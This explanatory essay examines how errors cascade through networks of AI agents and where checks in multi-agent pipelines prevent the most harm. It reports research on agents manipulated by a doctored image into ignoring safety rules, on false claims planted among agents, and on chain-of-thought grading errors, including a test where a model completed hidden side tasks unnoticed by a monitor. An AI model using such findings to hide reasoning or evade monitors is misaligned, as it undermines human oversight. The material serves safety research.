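In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow examined systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that each step follows so quickly from the last that nobody has time to intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, however careful the staff are.

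The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 fits this description. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only whether the valve had received the command to close. Operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted. Like the forecast of 105,000 units, the signal from the light was plausible but false.

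Safety devices can add to a system's complexity. Cloudflare's limit on the size of its feature file, for example, caused a worldwide outage when the file exceeded it.

Chains of AI agents seem to have both of Perrow's properties, since they can connect to new tools while running and act within seconds. But Perrow offered no precise way to measure complexity or coupling, so his theory can't predict how often accidents will happen or how bad they will be. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, also pointed out that some organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, run hazardous systems for years with very few serious accidents. These organisations rely on constant training and close attention to small faults. Such habits take years to build, but AI developers replace their models every few months.

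### Why small failures are a poor guide to large ones

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) gives a more exact account of how a system can look stable and then fail. Each agent in the model switches from "off" to "on" when a large enough share of its neighbours have switched. If the threshold is 18%, an agent with five neighbours switches as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%, while an agent with six neighbours needs two of them to switch first.

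A large cascade can start only if agents that a single neighbour can tip are linked to each other across the network. When agents have few connections, the network is split into separate groups and cascades stay small. When they have many, most agents cannot be tipped by a single neighbour, so nearly every shock dies out at once.

Just below the point where cascades become impossible, one can still spread through almost the whole network, because a thin web of easily tipped agents still runs through it. If a shock hits that web, all of those agents switch, and the more stable agents follow because they now have several switched neighbours. In 1,000 simulated trials with 1,000 agents and about six connections each, one cascade took over practically the whole network, while the others stayed small, even though the initial shocks were no smaller.

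An AI agent that believes a claim once enough of its sources repeat it would behave roughly like this. With more sources, most errors would die out sooner, but the rare error that survived could spread further. With enough sources, or a high enough threshold for belief, large cascades no longer occur.

A second model, from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), covers two networks that depend on each other. In its example, power stations depend on computers for control, and the computers depend on the power stations for electricity. To keep working, each node needs one particular node in the other network and a connection to the main body of its own. If some power stations fail, the computers they supply fail too. This cuts other computers off from their network, which disables the power stations those computers control, and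 so on.

Suppose the nodes in a random network have four connections each on average. The formulas imply that a single such network keeps a connected core, which shrinks gradually, until it has lost 75% of its nodes at random. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse after losing only 39%. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from about 31% to practically zero.

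Hubs protect a single network against random failures, because most of the nodes that fail have few connections. Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs make paired networks more vulnerable to such failures, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node does.

Both models assume that nothing recovers. Watts's agents never switch back, and Buldyrev and colleagues' nodes have no backup generators or repair crews. The models therefore show how far a failure could spread, but not whether the damage would last. Real systems also depend on each other less strictly than the models assume. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) describes work on connected power grids in which moderate coupling reduced the impact of cascades, presumably because one grid can take some of another's load. Nobody seems to have measured where today's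 networks of AI systems would fall in either model.

### What AI risk researchers conclude

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applies this research to AI agents. According to the paper, networks could become faster as agents take over tasks from people. They could also become larger, because software is easy to copy, and denser, because a general-purpose agent can deal with many kinds of partner. In Watts's model, greater density could make large cascades more or less likely, depending on how dense the network already is.

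The researchers also warn, more broadly, that systems can each work as intended and still do harm together. In a harmless example from 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until a biology textbook was listed at $24 million. Testing either program alone might have revealed no problem. The price did no damage because a sale also needed a willing buyer.

Hammond and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gu and colleagues with a network of up to a million agents. A single doctored image made agents ignore their safety rules and pass the image on. The number of steps the image took to spread through the network grew with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at every step, for instance, reaching a million would take 20 steps and reaching a billion would take 30. But Gu and colleagues designed the image to spread, and an accidental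 error would rarely be so well suited to spreading.

A catastrophe might also happen without one large cascade. Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), contrasts a decisive event, such as a takeover by a far more intelligent AI, with smaller harms that gradually accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. On this view, even an error that engineers fix within a day can add to the accumulated harm if it leaves institutions a little weaker or less trusted. This possibility is a reason to take small cascades seriously, but the idea is hard to test because nobody knows where such a threshold lies or how close society is to it.

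Official and expert assessments treat the risk as serious but do not quantify it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites research arguing that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, and concludes that no party can prevent compounding failures alone. Comments collected in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, include a concern that agents will exploit weaknesses faster than people can intervene. These are informed opinions, not measurements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says errors can pass between agents and agents built on the same model may fail together, but it describes the evidence from deployed systems as limited.

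### When AI systems help to build AI systems

AI development is the chain that matters most to this argument, because each model helps build the next. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that the company used Claude Mythos Preview heavily to write code and generate data, including in work on training and security. A fault in such a model could enter its successor through bad code or training examples. If the model also graded or monitored the successor, it might miss the same fault, since related models tend to share errors.

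Early mistakes may be especially hard to correct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment by Barrak in which one agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they inherited.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless cascade through several of the company's models, which developed an odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. The habit was strongest in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate elsewhere.

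The cause was a fault in reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The habit then spread to answers written without that personality. Developers also reuse one model's answers to train later ones, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the training examples for GPT-5.5.

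OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. To suppress the habit in that model, the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The published figures don't separate the spread caused by reused answers from the spread caused by a single model generalising what it had learned. Still, the case shows that a small grading error can persist beyond the model in which people first notice it, even when its effect is an easily searchable word.

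A more worrying mistake affected the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. If the grader can see this reasoning during training, the model may be rewarded for reasoning that looks good and may learn to leave out whatever would lower its score. Both Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep graders from seeing it.

Anthropic found that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to its reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected tasks were using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and math problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that a separate error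 had already exposed the chain of thought in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes.

OpenAI made a similar mistake when it accidentally graded its models' chains of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL). *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists GPT-5.4 Thinking, two smaller "mini" models, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 among those affected. A new automated system found the problem after OpenAI had released the models.

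These began as correlated failures, because one faulty process affected several models directly, but they could also become cascades. Mythos Preview's early training included transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones in the same way. Redwood Research points out that later models could partly inherit the effects, and experiments on subliminal learning suggest that filtering the text might not always prevent this.

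Anthropic does not know whether its training error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason covertly or keep secrets. In one test, the model had to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long chains of thought, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. The training error could have caused this increase, or the model's greater capability could have. In another test, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance on mathematics problems, so it was probably not hiding information in the wording.

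OpenAI found no clear loss in its ability to monitor the affected models but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but that rating covers harmful actions by the model and explicitly excludes honest mistakes. It is therefore little help in judging whether an ordinary bug could pass from one generation of models to the next. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had made errors in training and monitoring, and that the standard of rigour they reflected would not be good enough for more capable models.

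### Why most cascades stop

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against expecting sudden AI catastrophes. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades because people and institutions had to adapt before using them widely. In their view, organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous, and companies, courts and regulators have time to learn from early accidents. They favour ordinary engineering protections, such as fail-safes and limits on what a system may do, together with institutions that can absorb harm and recover.

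The record so far supports them. Even after the CrowdStrike outage, most machines were working again within days. Errors at AI companies also face many kinds of checks, from employees who notice strange wording to outside researchers who review the companies' reports.

But this record is too short to settle the matter. If each large outage had a 3% chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophe in 100 outages. AI systems are also taking on tasks they did not have during most of those outages, so past rates may not apply.

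Differences between consumers are also less protective than they seem. A company that checks every figure will stop errors that another company accepts. But when Watts let thresholds vary around the same average, large cascades became possible in more networks, because some agents were now very easy to tip and could start a cascade that later overcame the cautious ones. Varying the number of connections made large cascades possible in fewer networks, because many agents then had few links and could not pass much on, although a shock to a highly connected agent was more dangerous than a shock to a random one. Diversity therefore helps most when the systems that are easy to tip are not also the well-connected ones.

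Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies. A hospital may take years to approve a new model, but Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before offering it to any customer, and later wrote that it had not known at the time how much risk the model posed. The argument gives more reason to think that a faulty model would not soon be running hospitals and power stations than to think that its developer would find the fault before training the next model.

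### What would make a cascade irreversible

Some harm is permanent as soon as it happens. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, largely because of software faults, and several of them died. An older model had one of the same faults, but separate hardware locks kept it from hurting anyone. The manufacturer left those locks out of the Therac-25. Only 11 of the machines were in use, which limited the harm. A catastrophe would require systems in many places to take dangerous physical actions before anyone could stop them, with no independent safeguard such as those locks.

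A failure can also last because it disables the means of repair. In October 2021, a mistake during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet. Many of the tools its engineers needed for the repair relied on the same network. The company had to send people to the data centres, where physical security slowed them, and the outage lasted about six hours. The repair was possible because people could still reach the equipment and knew how to operate it. It would have been much harder if power and communications had failed together, as in the model of paired networks, or if engineers had come to depend on a faulty AI system for diagnosis.

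The last possibility is a fault that stays hidden until it has spread almost everywhere. A rollback needs a version from before the error, and the longer the error goes unnoticed, the older that version must be. OpenAI removed the Nerdy personality in March, about four months after the first clear sign of its goblins in November, and by then it had released GPT-5.4. If developers train a new generation every two months and take a year to find a fault, the fault can reach six generations. Those models may also have written code and data that remain in use after the developer withdraws the models.

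Errors in grading reasoning deserve attention because they could make other faults harder to see. Less revealing reasoning is not dangerous by itself. To cause a catastrophe, a model would also need a harmful tendency, enough access to act on it, and a way past the checks that don't rely on reading its reasoning. There is no public evidence that these conditions were all met in the cases at Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers found the errors in time to change how they trained later models, and OpenAI's mistake did not affect GPT-5.5.

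## Where in a chain does a check prevent the most harm?

The automated system that found OpenAI's grading mistake would have prevented more harm if it had run during training, before the company released the models. Checks take time and money, so an operator cannot put one at every point in a chain. Experiments that compare positions seem at first to give conflicting results about which is best.

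### What one check is worth

A check on a step's input prevents a wrong output only if the input was wrong, the check catches the error, and the step then does its own work correctly. Anand and Singh turn this into a cost rule. A check is worth buying if

k < L × (1 − g) × m × c

Here k is the price of the check and L is the loss from one wrong output. As before, g is the fresh error rate, m is the share of inputs that are wrong, and c is the catch rate.

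Suppose g is 2%, m is 4%, c is 75% and a wrong output costs $1. The right-hand side comes to 2.9 cents, so a check that costs 5 cents loses money.

Anand and Singh calculate what a check is worth when an output has one consumer. Their paper doesn't cover outputs with many consumers, but the rule extends easily. If n consumers each stand to lose L, the total potential loss is n times L. With 200 consumers, the same 5-cent check is worth $5.88, and with only two it is worth slightly more than it costs. The check also has to come before the output branches, because 200 separate checks would cost $10. This extension assumes that no consumer would have caught the error unaided. If each would have caught half of the errors, the central check is worth half as much.

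The rule treats m as fixed, which is reasonable when adding one check but not when adding many. In a long chain with no checks, nearly every output ends up wrong. With the 75% check at every step, the share of wrong outputs would settle at 2.6%. The average loss per output would fall from nearly $1 to less than 3 cents, so each check would be well worth its 5 cents. The check that lost money in the example was added to a chain that already had fairly good checks.

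L also depends on position in the chain. If nobody acts on an intermediate result, an error in it does harm only if it survives to the end. If two later steps each catch half of the errors they inherit, about a quarter get through, so an earlier check prevents about a quarter as much harm as it would without those steps. No later step can catch errors made in the last one.

Moving a check later in a chain therefore has opposing effects. The check becomes more valuable because more errors have entered and fewer steps remain to correct them. But errors also become harder to recognise, as the wrong cost figure in the Boeing report did, so the check catches a smaller share of them.

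### Early gates in a reporting pipeline

Singh and Pawar compared places to put a check in their pipeline of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer agents. They again planted wrong figures in the researcher's output, and the check was a number-matching program. In one version, the program ran only after the reviewer. In another, it ran at each of the three handovers and passed a note about any error to the next agent.

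Without checks, 60.7% of the planted errors reached the final report. With a check at the end, 58.4% did, and with checks at every handover, 16.2% did. The share of reports free of planted errors rose from 18.6% without checks to 68.6% with all three checks.

This comparison is unfair because the final check could detect errors but not correct them. No agent came after it to rewrite the report, so the two-point improvement can only be chance. In Singh and Pawar's separate detection test, a similar program recognised 67% of the planted errors at that stage. A final check that could send the report back for rewriting might have removed many of them.

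Singh and Pawar conclude that operators should first put a gate after the researcher, and that a gate after the writer is hardly worth adding. The gate after the researcher flagged 75.4% of the errors, and all three gates together flagged 76.9%. But both percentages are out of all the planted errors, including those that had already disappeared from the text.

| Gate placed after | Planted errors it flagged | Planted errors still in the text |
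|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% |

Assuming every flagged error was still in the text, the gate after the analyst caught about 74% of the errors it could have caught, close to the 78% caught after the researcher. The gate after the writer caught about 43%. Errors became harder to catch in the writer's prose, but much less so than the raw figures suggest.

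The early gate may also have depended on the second one. After the early gate had run, 70.2% of the wrong figures still appeared in the analyst's text, compared with 92.2% when there were no gates. The difference was larger one step later, in the writer's text, where 24.6% appeared with the gates and 65.9% without them. Perhaps the analyst often repeated a figure despite the first warning, and the second warning led to its removal. Singh and Pawar did not test the first gate alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

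Repeating the same test found very few new errors. If the three gates had missed errors independently, only 10.6% would have escaped all of them, but 23.1% did. The reports contained fewer than that only because some of the figures dropped out of the text on their own. Gates that use the same program can be expected to miss many of the same errors. If the program can't match "71200" to "$71.2 billion" at one handover, it is unlikely to do so at the next.

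### Why another experiment favours the last step

Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, came to a different conclusion in *Sherlock*. They had a language model plan the steps for many reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks, which produced more than 100 different layouts. They then damaged one step at a time, reran everything after it and measured how much worse the final answer became.

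The damage took three forms: a faulty output in place of the step's own, altered instructions, and missing context from earlier steps. Ro and colleagues weighted these by how often similar failures occurred in an earlier study of agent teams, so faulty outputs received about half the weight.

Faults in the last step did the most harm, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle steps did the least harm because later steps could often correct them. Among the middle steps, those that combined many inputs were the most vulnerable.

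The number of later steps that used an output made almost no difference in this experiment. This doesn't rule out multiplying L by the number of consumers, because each task had only one final answer. All the branches eventually rejoined, so an error that passed through five of them could still spoil only one answer. When separate companies install the same faulty package, each has its own loss. The n in the cost rule should therefore count separate losses rather than all the later steps that use an output.

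Ro and colleagues' policy is to check the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs, until the budget runs out. It improved accuracy more than random or evenly spaced checks with the same budget. Their full system raised accuracy by 18.3% on average compared with no checks, but it also chose a suitable type of check for each task, so the gain was not due to placement alone. The agents ran on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024, and stronger models might correct more of the errors from earlier steps.

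The two experiments differ in where errors start and in whether the last check can repair them. Singh and Pawar planted every error in the first agent's output, where an early gate could examine all of them. Ro and colleagues put faults throughout the chain, including in the last step, which no earlier check can protect. Their checks could also replace a bad answer with a better one.

A short calculation shows when each position is better. Suppose an operator can afford one check. Early in the chain, it can catch only the share f of all errors that have already started. At the end, it can catch errors from any step, but at a lower rate. The early position is better if

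f × early catch rate > late catch rate

In Singh and Pawar's detection test, GPT-4o flagged 72% of the planted errors in the researcher's output and 51% in the final report. At those rates, checking the researcher's output catches more errors than checking the final report only if more than 71% of all errors start with the researcher. For the number-matching program, the threshold is almost the same, at 73%.

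This assumes that the final check can repair whatever it finds. If it can't, even a mediocre early check is better. Late repairs also take more effort, because the analyst and writer have to redo their work. An operator can estimate f by tracing a sample of past failures to the steps where they began.

### Before an action that nobody can undo

Many chains end in an action, such as making a payment or deleting a file, and in those chains the check has to come before the action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes between checking the whole plan before anything runs, checking each action just before the agent carries it out, and analysing the record afterwards. According to the survey, checking afterwards cannot prevent harm during the run. Checking the whole plan can, but only if the agent has a complete plan to check.

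*Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a way to check individual actions without a language model. If an agent is about to run the search command grep, for example, the check confirms that grep exists on that computer, that the command's syntax is valid and that grep supports every option in it. If any of these conditions isn't met, the check refuses the command and the agent can try again. It will sometimes refuse a valid command, but the agent can recover from a refusal more easily than from a destructive mistake. The method is meant for agents that make mistakes, not those that try to get around it.

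A check like this would pass the order for 105,000 units because it was valid in form. An action like that also needs a size limit or a comparison with outside data.

Many designs seem to have no check at this point. *Agentproof* (2026) presents a tool that examines a workflow's layout before the workflow is used. It can check, for example, whether an agent could reach a destructive tool without a person's approval. Missing approval steps were common in the 18 workflows examined. The tool takes less than a second for a layout of up to 5,000 steps, so there is little reason not to run one like it. However, it cannot judge whether what the agents write is true.

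### Checking the hub

A coordinator is another obvious place for a check, because in experiments by Xie and colleagues an error planted there reached every agent. The researchers built a screening layer that intercepts messages between agents, splits them into single claims, and compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. It lets confirmed claims through and sends contradictions back to the sender to rewrite.

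Most new claims are neither confirmed nor contradicted, and the layer can handle these in three ways. The light setting passes them on with a warning label. The hubs-only setting verifies them if they come from a coordinator or another agent that combines or summarises others' work. The full setting verifies all of them, using a language model and a collection of reference facts.

Xie and colleagues planted false claims in three frameworks for agent teams, disguising some as company policy or urgent security notices. They compared the three settings with asking each agent to review its own message before sending it.

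| Type of check | False claim kept out of the result | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Light screening | 89% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Hubs only | 93% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Full checking | 94% | 57,600 | 218 |

On average, checking only hubs gave almost the same protection as full checking while using a little over half the tokens. But no single framework had both the benefit and the saving. Almost all the benefit came from LangGraph, which has a coordinator. When the false claim was disguised as company policy, light screening kept it out of 58% of LangGraph's results, and hubs-only checking kept it out of 86%. But hubs-only checking used as many tokens there as full checking, presumably because nearly everything in that team passes through the coordinator.

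The token savings came from the other two frameworks. In AutoGen, where all the agents share one conversation, the hubs-only setting used almost as many tokens as light screening and protected no better. In MetaGPT, where the agents work in a line, it used about half as many tokens as full checking but protected less than two points better than light screening. A hub is therefore a good place for a check when the team really has one, though the check may still use many tokens.

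A check must also be able to stop a message. When Xie and colleagues removed the blocking step and left the rest of the layer running, the team kept the false claim out in only 3% of runs, compared with 2% for a team without protection. The team with the partial layer also used nearly five times as many tokens as the unprotected team. Singh and Pawar's final check had the same weakness, since it detected errors that nobody then corrected.

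The layer's success also depended on having the right facts available. Xie and colleagues built the reference collection themselves, so it may have covered the planted claims better than a company's own records would. In terms of their growth condition, screening makes agents less likely to adopt an error and more likely to drop one, but it cannot reliably do either for a claim it cannot test.

### Helping one agent instead of all of them

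An agent other than the coordinator may need a check most. *From Local Errors to System Failures* offers a way to find that agent by separating each agent's own mistakes from those it inherited. The researchers first measured how strongly each agent responds to errors in its input. When a team's work got worse, they subtracted from each agent's decline the part it should have inherited from earlier agents. The agent with the largest remaining decline was the likely source.

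To test a method for finding the agent where an error began, *From Local Errors to System Failures* disabled a known agent's function and checked whether the method identified that agent. It did so 77% of the time, compared with 43% for simply picking the agent whose output had changed most. It also reduced false positives from 23% to 5%. The simpler approach often picks an agent that has only passed on another agent's error.

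Finding the right agent made repairs more effective. Disabling agents had reduced the teams' accuracy to about 17%. Restoring the original instructions of the one agent the method picked raised it to 31%, close to the 32% of undamaged teams.

The researchers also supplied retrieved documents as evidence, either to every agent or only to the one they had selected. Giving the documents to one agent used 55 to 60% as many tokens as giving them to all. Accuracy was 4 percentage points higher than when every agent had the evidence with the largest of three Qwen models, 2 points lower with the smallest, and more than 2 points lower with the third. Giving the documents to the selected agent also produced better results than giving them to the agents at the start of the chain, and used fewer tokens.

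The teams in that comparison worked from undamaged inputs, so the comparison shows that well-placed evidence improves answers in general, not that it stops a planted error. The method also requires an undamaged run for comparison and about 100 measurements per agent, which is practical for a workflow that runs thousands of times a day but not for a team that an AI assembles for a single job.

### Is a coordinator itself a check?

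A coordinator that reads its workers' results before combining them might catch errors without any separate check. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of layout, model and task. (This is Yubin Kim of Google and MIT, not the Kim who measured shared errors between models.)

One study reports that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose agents worked separately, and by 4.4 in teams with a central coordinator. In the separate teams, a final agent joined the answers without comparing them.

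These numbers are estimates, from the agents' transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, and they don't count wrong answers. The difference in failed tasks was less dramatic. Teams without coordination failed 63.0% of their tasks on average, and those with a coordinator failed 53.7%. A single agent failed 53.4%, so the coordinator did little more than offset the disadvantage of splitting up the work.

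Kim and colleagues found no clear overall effect of error amplification on performance in a regression that controlled for other features of each team (p = 0.658, so chance could easily produce the result). They found some sign that amplification did more harm on tasks that a single agent handled well. However, they calculated only one amplification value for each of the five layouts and used it for every task. With only five values, a regression can hardly separate the effect of amplification from that of the layouts' other differences.

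Besides checking, the coordinator divided up the tasks. Compared with a single agent, this raised the average score by 81% on financial analysis but lowered it by 50% on a planning game where each step depended on the one before. The study is therefore weak evidence for adding a coordinator as a safeguard. If a team already has one, Xie and colleagues' results are a better reason to check the coordinator's messages.

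### False alarms

The cost rule leaves out the correct outputs that a check holds back by mistake. These can outnumber the errors it catches, even when the check seems accurate, because most outputs are correct. If 40 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a check that catches 75% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs will catch 30 errors and raise 48 false alarms.

If a is the false alarm rate and F is the cost of dealing with one false alarm, the rule for a single consumer becomes

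k + (1 − m) × a × F < L × (1 − g) × m × c

With F at 50 cents, false alarms cost an average of 2.4 cents per output. Catching errors was worth 2.9 cents in the earlier example, so the check would have to cost half a cent or less to be worth running. F may be larger at a hub, since one false alarm can hold up every consumer.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that check citations, found this problem with language models as checkers. The models are worth using mainly where errors are common or where a person will review the flagged items. They also cost about a hundred times as much as rule-based tools, which check an entry for a fraction of a cent. One rule-based tool performed about as well on its own as language-model agents that could use it.

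Only one of the 266 interventions by Singh and Pawar's gates was a false alarm. But in 87 cases, the gate removed a wrong figure and the next agent did not replace it with the right one, which left a gap in the report. These gaps probably explain much of the drop in report quality, from 4.16 out of 5 without any checks to 3.93 with gates. Passing the correct value to the next agent along with the warning might help.

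A check can also look safe because it stops nearly all work. Xie and colleagues tested AGrail, a tool that judged whole messages instead of single claims. It kept the false claim out of 79% of results, but only 11% of its runs produced a usable result, compared with 91% for hubs-only screening.

### Delay

In Ro and colleagues' measurements, some methods of checking with a language model took up to 29 times as long as the step they were checking and cost up to 53 times as much. Most of that time was wasted, because the check usually left the answer unchanged.

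Their remedy is to let the next steps start while the check is still running. This shortened the average time to a fully checked result by 22% to 49%, depending on the tasks. If the check changed the answer, the system kept the later work only when the new answer was similar enough to the original, and otherwise discarded and repeated it. For code and mathematics, no quick measure of similarity was reliable, so the system repeated the later work after any change.

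Later steps can safely start before a check is finished only if their work stays inside the system. A step that sends an email or pays an invoice has to wait for the check. When an output has many consumers, a staged rollout is a compromise, because only a few of them use the output before the check is finished.

Slow corrections can also do harm. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models agents that hold a numerical estimate and a checker that pushes it towards the truth. The checker works from an old version of the estimate, so it may correct an error that the agents have already fixed.

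Suppose an estimate is 100 too high and the checker removes 70% of the error it measures. If it uses the current value, the error shrinks to 30, then 9, then 2.7. If its information is two rounds old, the error goes from 100 to 30, then to −40, −110 and −131, because the checker keeps correcting an error that is already gone. The swings then get larger. With a two-round delay, Itkin proves that corrections are always safe in this model if they remove less than about 62% of the error, provided the agents' own discussion doesn't make them overshoot. A slow checker should therefore make smaller corrections or, better, read the current value before acting.

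This applies to quantities that a system adjusts repeatedly, such as a forecast or a stock level, and much less to a claim that is either true or false. Itkin's experiments with language models are inconclusive. In one, errors varied more with a longer delay in five of six models, but a program outside the models calculated the corrections. Another, with 400 factual questions, did not establish whether delay made the errors vary more or less.

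### When the check has the same fault

Operators who can't check every case often check the ones on which their agents disagree. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) shows when this is a mistake. In the paper's model, nine agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case out of ten they all rely on the same bad evidence and are wrong far more often. A checker that is wrong 2% of the time can replace the majority's verdict with its own.

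If bad evidence makes each agent wrong 80% of the time, checking the closest votes gives a final error rate of 7.9%, compared with 9.1% for checking the same number of votes at random. If it makes them wrong 90% of the time, random checking does better, with an error rate of 9.4% compared with 10.0%. Checking votes in order of expected benefit, which means starting with the unanimous ones, reduces the error rate to 6.7%.

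Unanimous votes are suspicious because independent agents seldom all agree. In ordinary cases, all nine agents are right only 13% of the time. When bad evidence has a 90% chance of misleading each agent, all nine are wrong 39% of the time. Bad evidence affects only a tenth of cases but accounts for 24% of the unanimous votes.

These results depend on the checker having better evidence than the agents. If bad evidence makes each agent wrong 80% of the time and always misleads the checker, checking every case gives an error rate of 11.8%, slightly worse than the 11.6% with no checks. This is because the checker replaces some correct majority verdicts with its own wrong ones. *VReAct* (2026) cites similar findings that language models become less accurate when they check their own work without outside feedback.

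Anand and Singh consider a check that uses few resources but relies on the same tool as the work it tests. For example, an agent might test its code with a program that is itself broken. In their example, the check's catch rate falls by four fifths when the tool fails. The operator can't see the failure directly but gets imperfect warning signs. The best policy is to use this check until the estimated probability of a failure reaches about 35%, then switch to a more resource-intensive one that doesn't need the tool.

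In their simulation, this policy left 13.7% of outputs wrong, compared with 18.3% for the best fixed mix of checks at the same cost. It had no advantage when the warning signs carried no information. They chose all the costs and rates themselves, so the 35% threshold is only an illustration. An independent check is worth keeping available even if it is too expensive for everyday use.

### An order of priority

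For a chain in which errors can start anywhere, the evidence supports this order:

1. Check the output just before it leaves the chain, whether as a final answer, a published file or an action. No later step can correct it, and its consumers may be numerous. The check must be able to block the output or send it back.
2. Check the first step's output against its source, before another agent turns it into calculations or prose. This comes first if the final check cannot repair anything, or if most errors start there. With catch rates like those in Singh and Pawar's test, "most" means more than about 70%.
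3. Check the coordinator, or whichever step combines the most inputs. Skip this if all the agents simply share one conversation.
4. Add further checks only where the cost rule, including false alarms, still favours them. A different kind of test is usually worth more here than a repeat of an earlier one.

The top position in this ranking depends most on Ro and colleagues' experiment, which used one small model and tasks with a single final answer. An operator can test the ranking on a copy of the chain by planting faults at each step, as Ro and colleagues did, and recording the damage and the cost of repairing it.

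The order changes when one output has many separate consumers. For the people who rely on it, a shared database entry or software package has already left the chain, even though it may appear in the middle of a diagram. Its owner should check it before releasing it, even if the same check would be too much work for any one of them.

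## How can an error be traced and withdrawn once it has spread?

Once other systems have built on an error, correcting the original helps only systems that haven't used it yet. If the author of the 47 skill files had deleted the invented react-codeshift command, the copies in other repositories would still have contained it, because a fork doesn't change unless its owner pulls in the update.

### Why a correction falls behind

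An error spreads as part of something people want, such as a forecast or a piece of code, but its correction has to be sent separately, and nobody downstream is waiting for it. If each consumer passes a correction on 80% of the time, it gets through three handovers only 51% of the time.

Even when a correction arrives, the consumer may not be able to match it to anything in their records. For example, someone who has only the final Boeing report, which describes supply chain disruptions, could do little with a notice that the researcher agent got one cost figure wrong.

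The order for 105,000 units shows how much work a full recall takes. The operator has to find every person and system that used the forecast, including undeclared consumers such as a finance spreadsheet somebody connected to it. The operator also has to mark the material quantities and supplier orders built on the forecast as suspect, even though they contain different numbers. Someone then has to cancel the orders or resell the materials. Finally, the operator has to confirm that nothing will bring the old figure back, such as an agent's saved plan or a nightly job that reloads a backup. Cloudflare's engineers stopped the production of new files for the same reason.

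Programmers can prepare for reversals by pairing each action with a compensating one, such as a booking with a cancellation. The compensating action seldom restores the original state exactly, and for a sent email the only one available is an apology. At a minimum, the operator needs a log of what each agent did.

A recall can also withdraw too much. If the forecast covered 400 products and only one figure was wrong, withdrawing everything built on it would delay 399 sound orders. To avoid that, the records have to link individual figures, not just whole files.

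### What happens to retracted papers

Scientific journals have retracted faulty papers for decades, and researchers have measured how well retraction works. The journal publishes a notice and usually marks the online copy of the paper, but doesn't change other papers that cite it.

Many retracted papers are still cited. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports 6,327 citations made after retraction. Of the 792 retracted papers that had been cited, 78% were cited at least once after retraction, and 30% were cited more often after retraction than before. In *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*, 47% of all citations to the retracted papers came at least a year after retraction.

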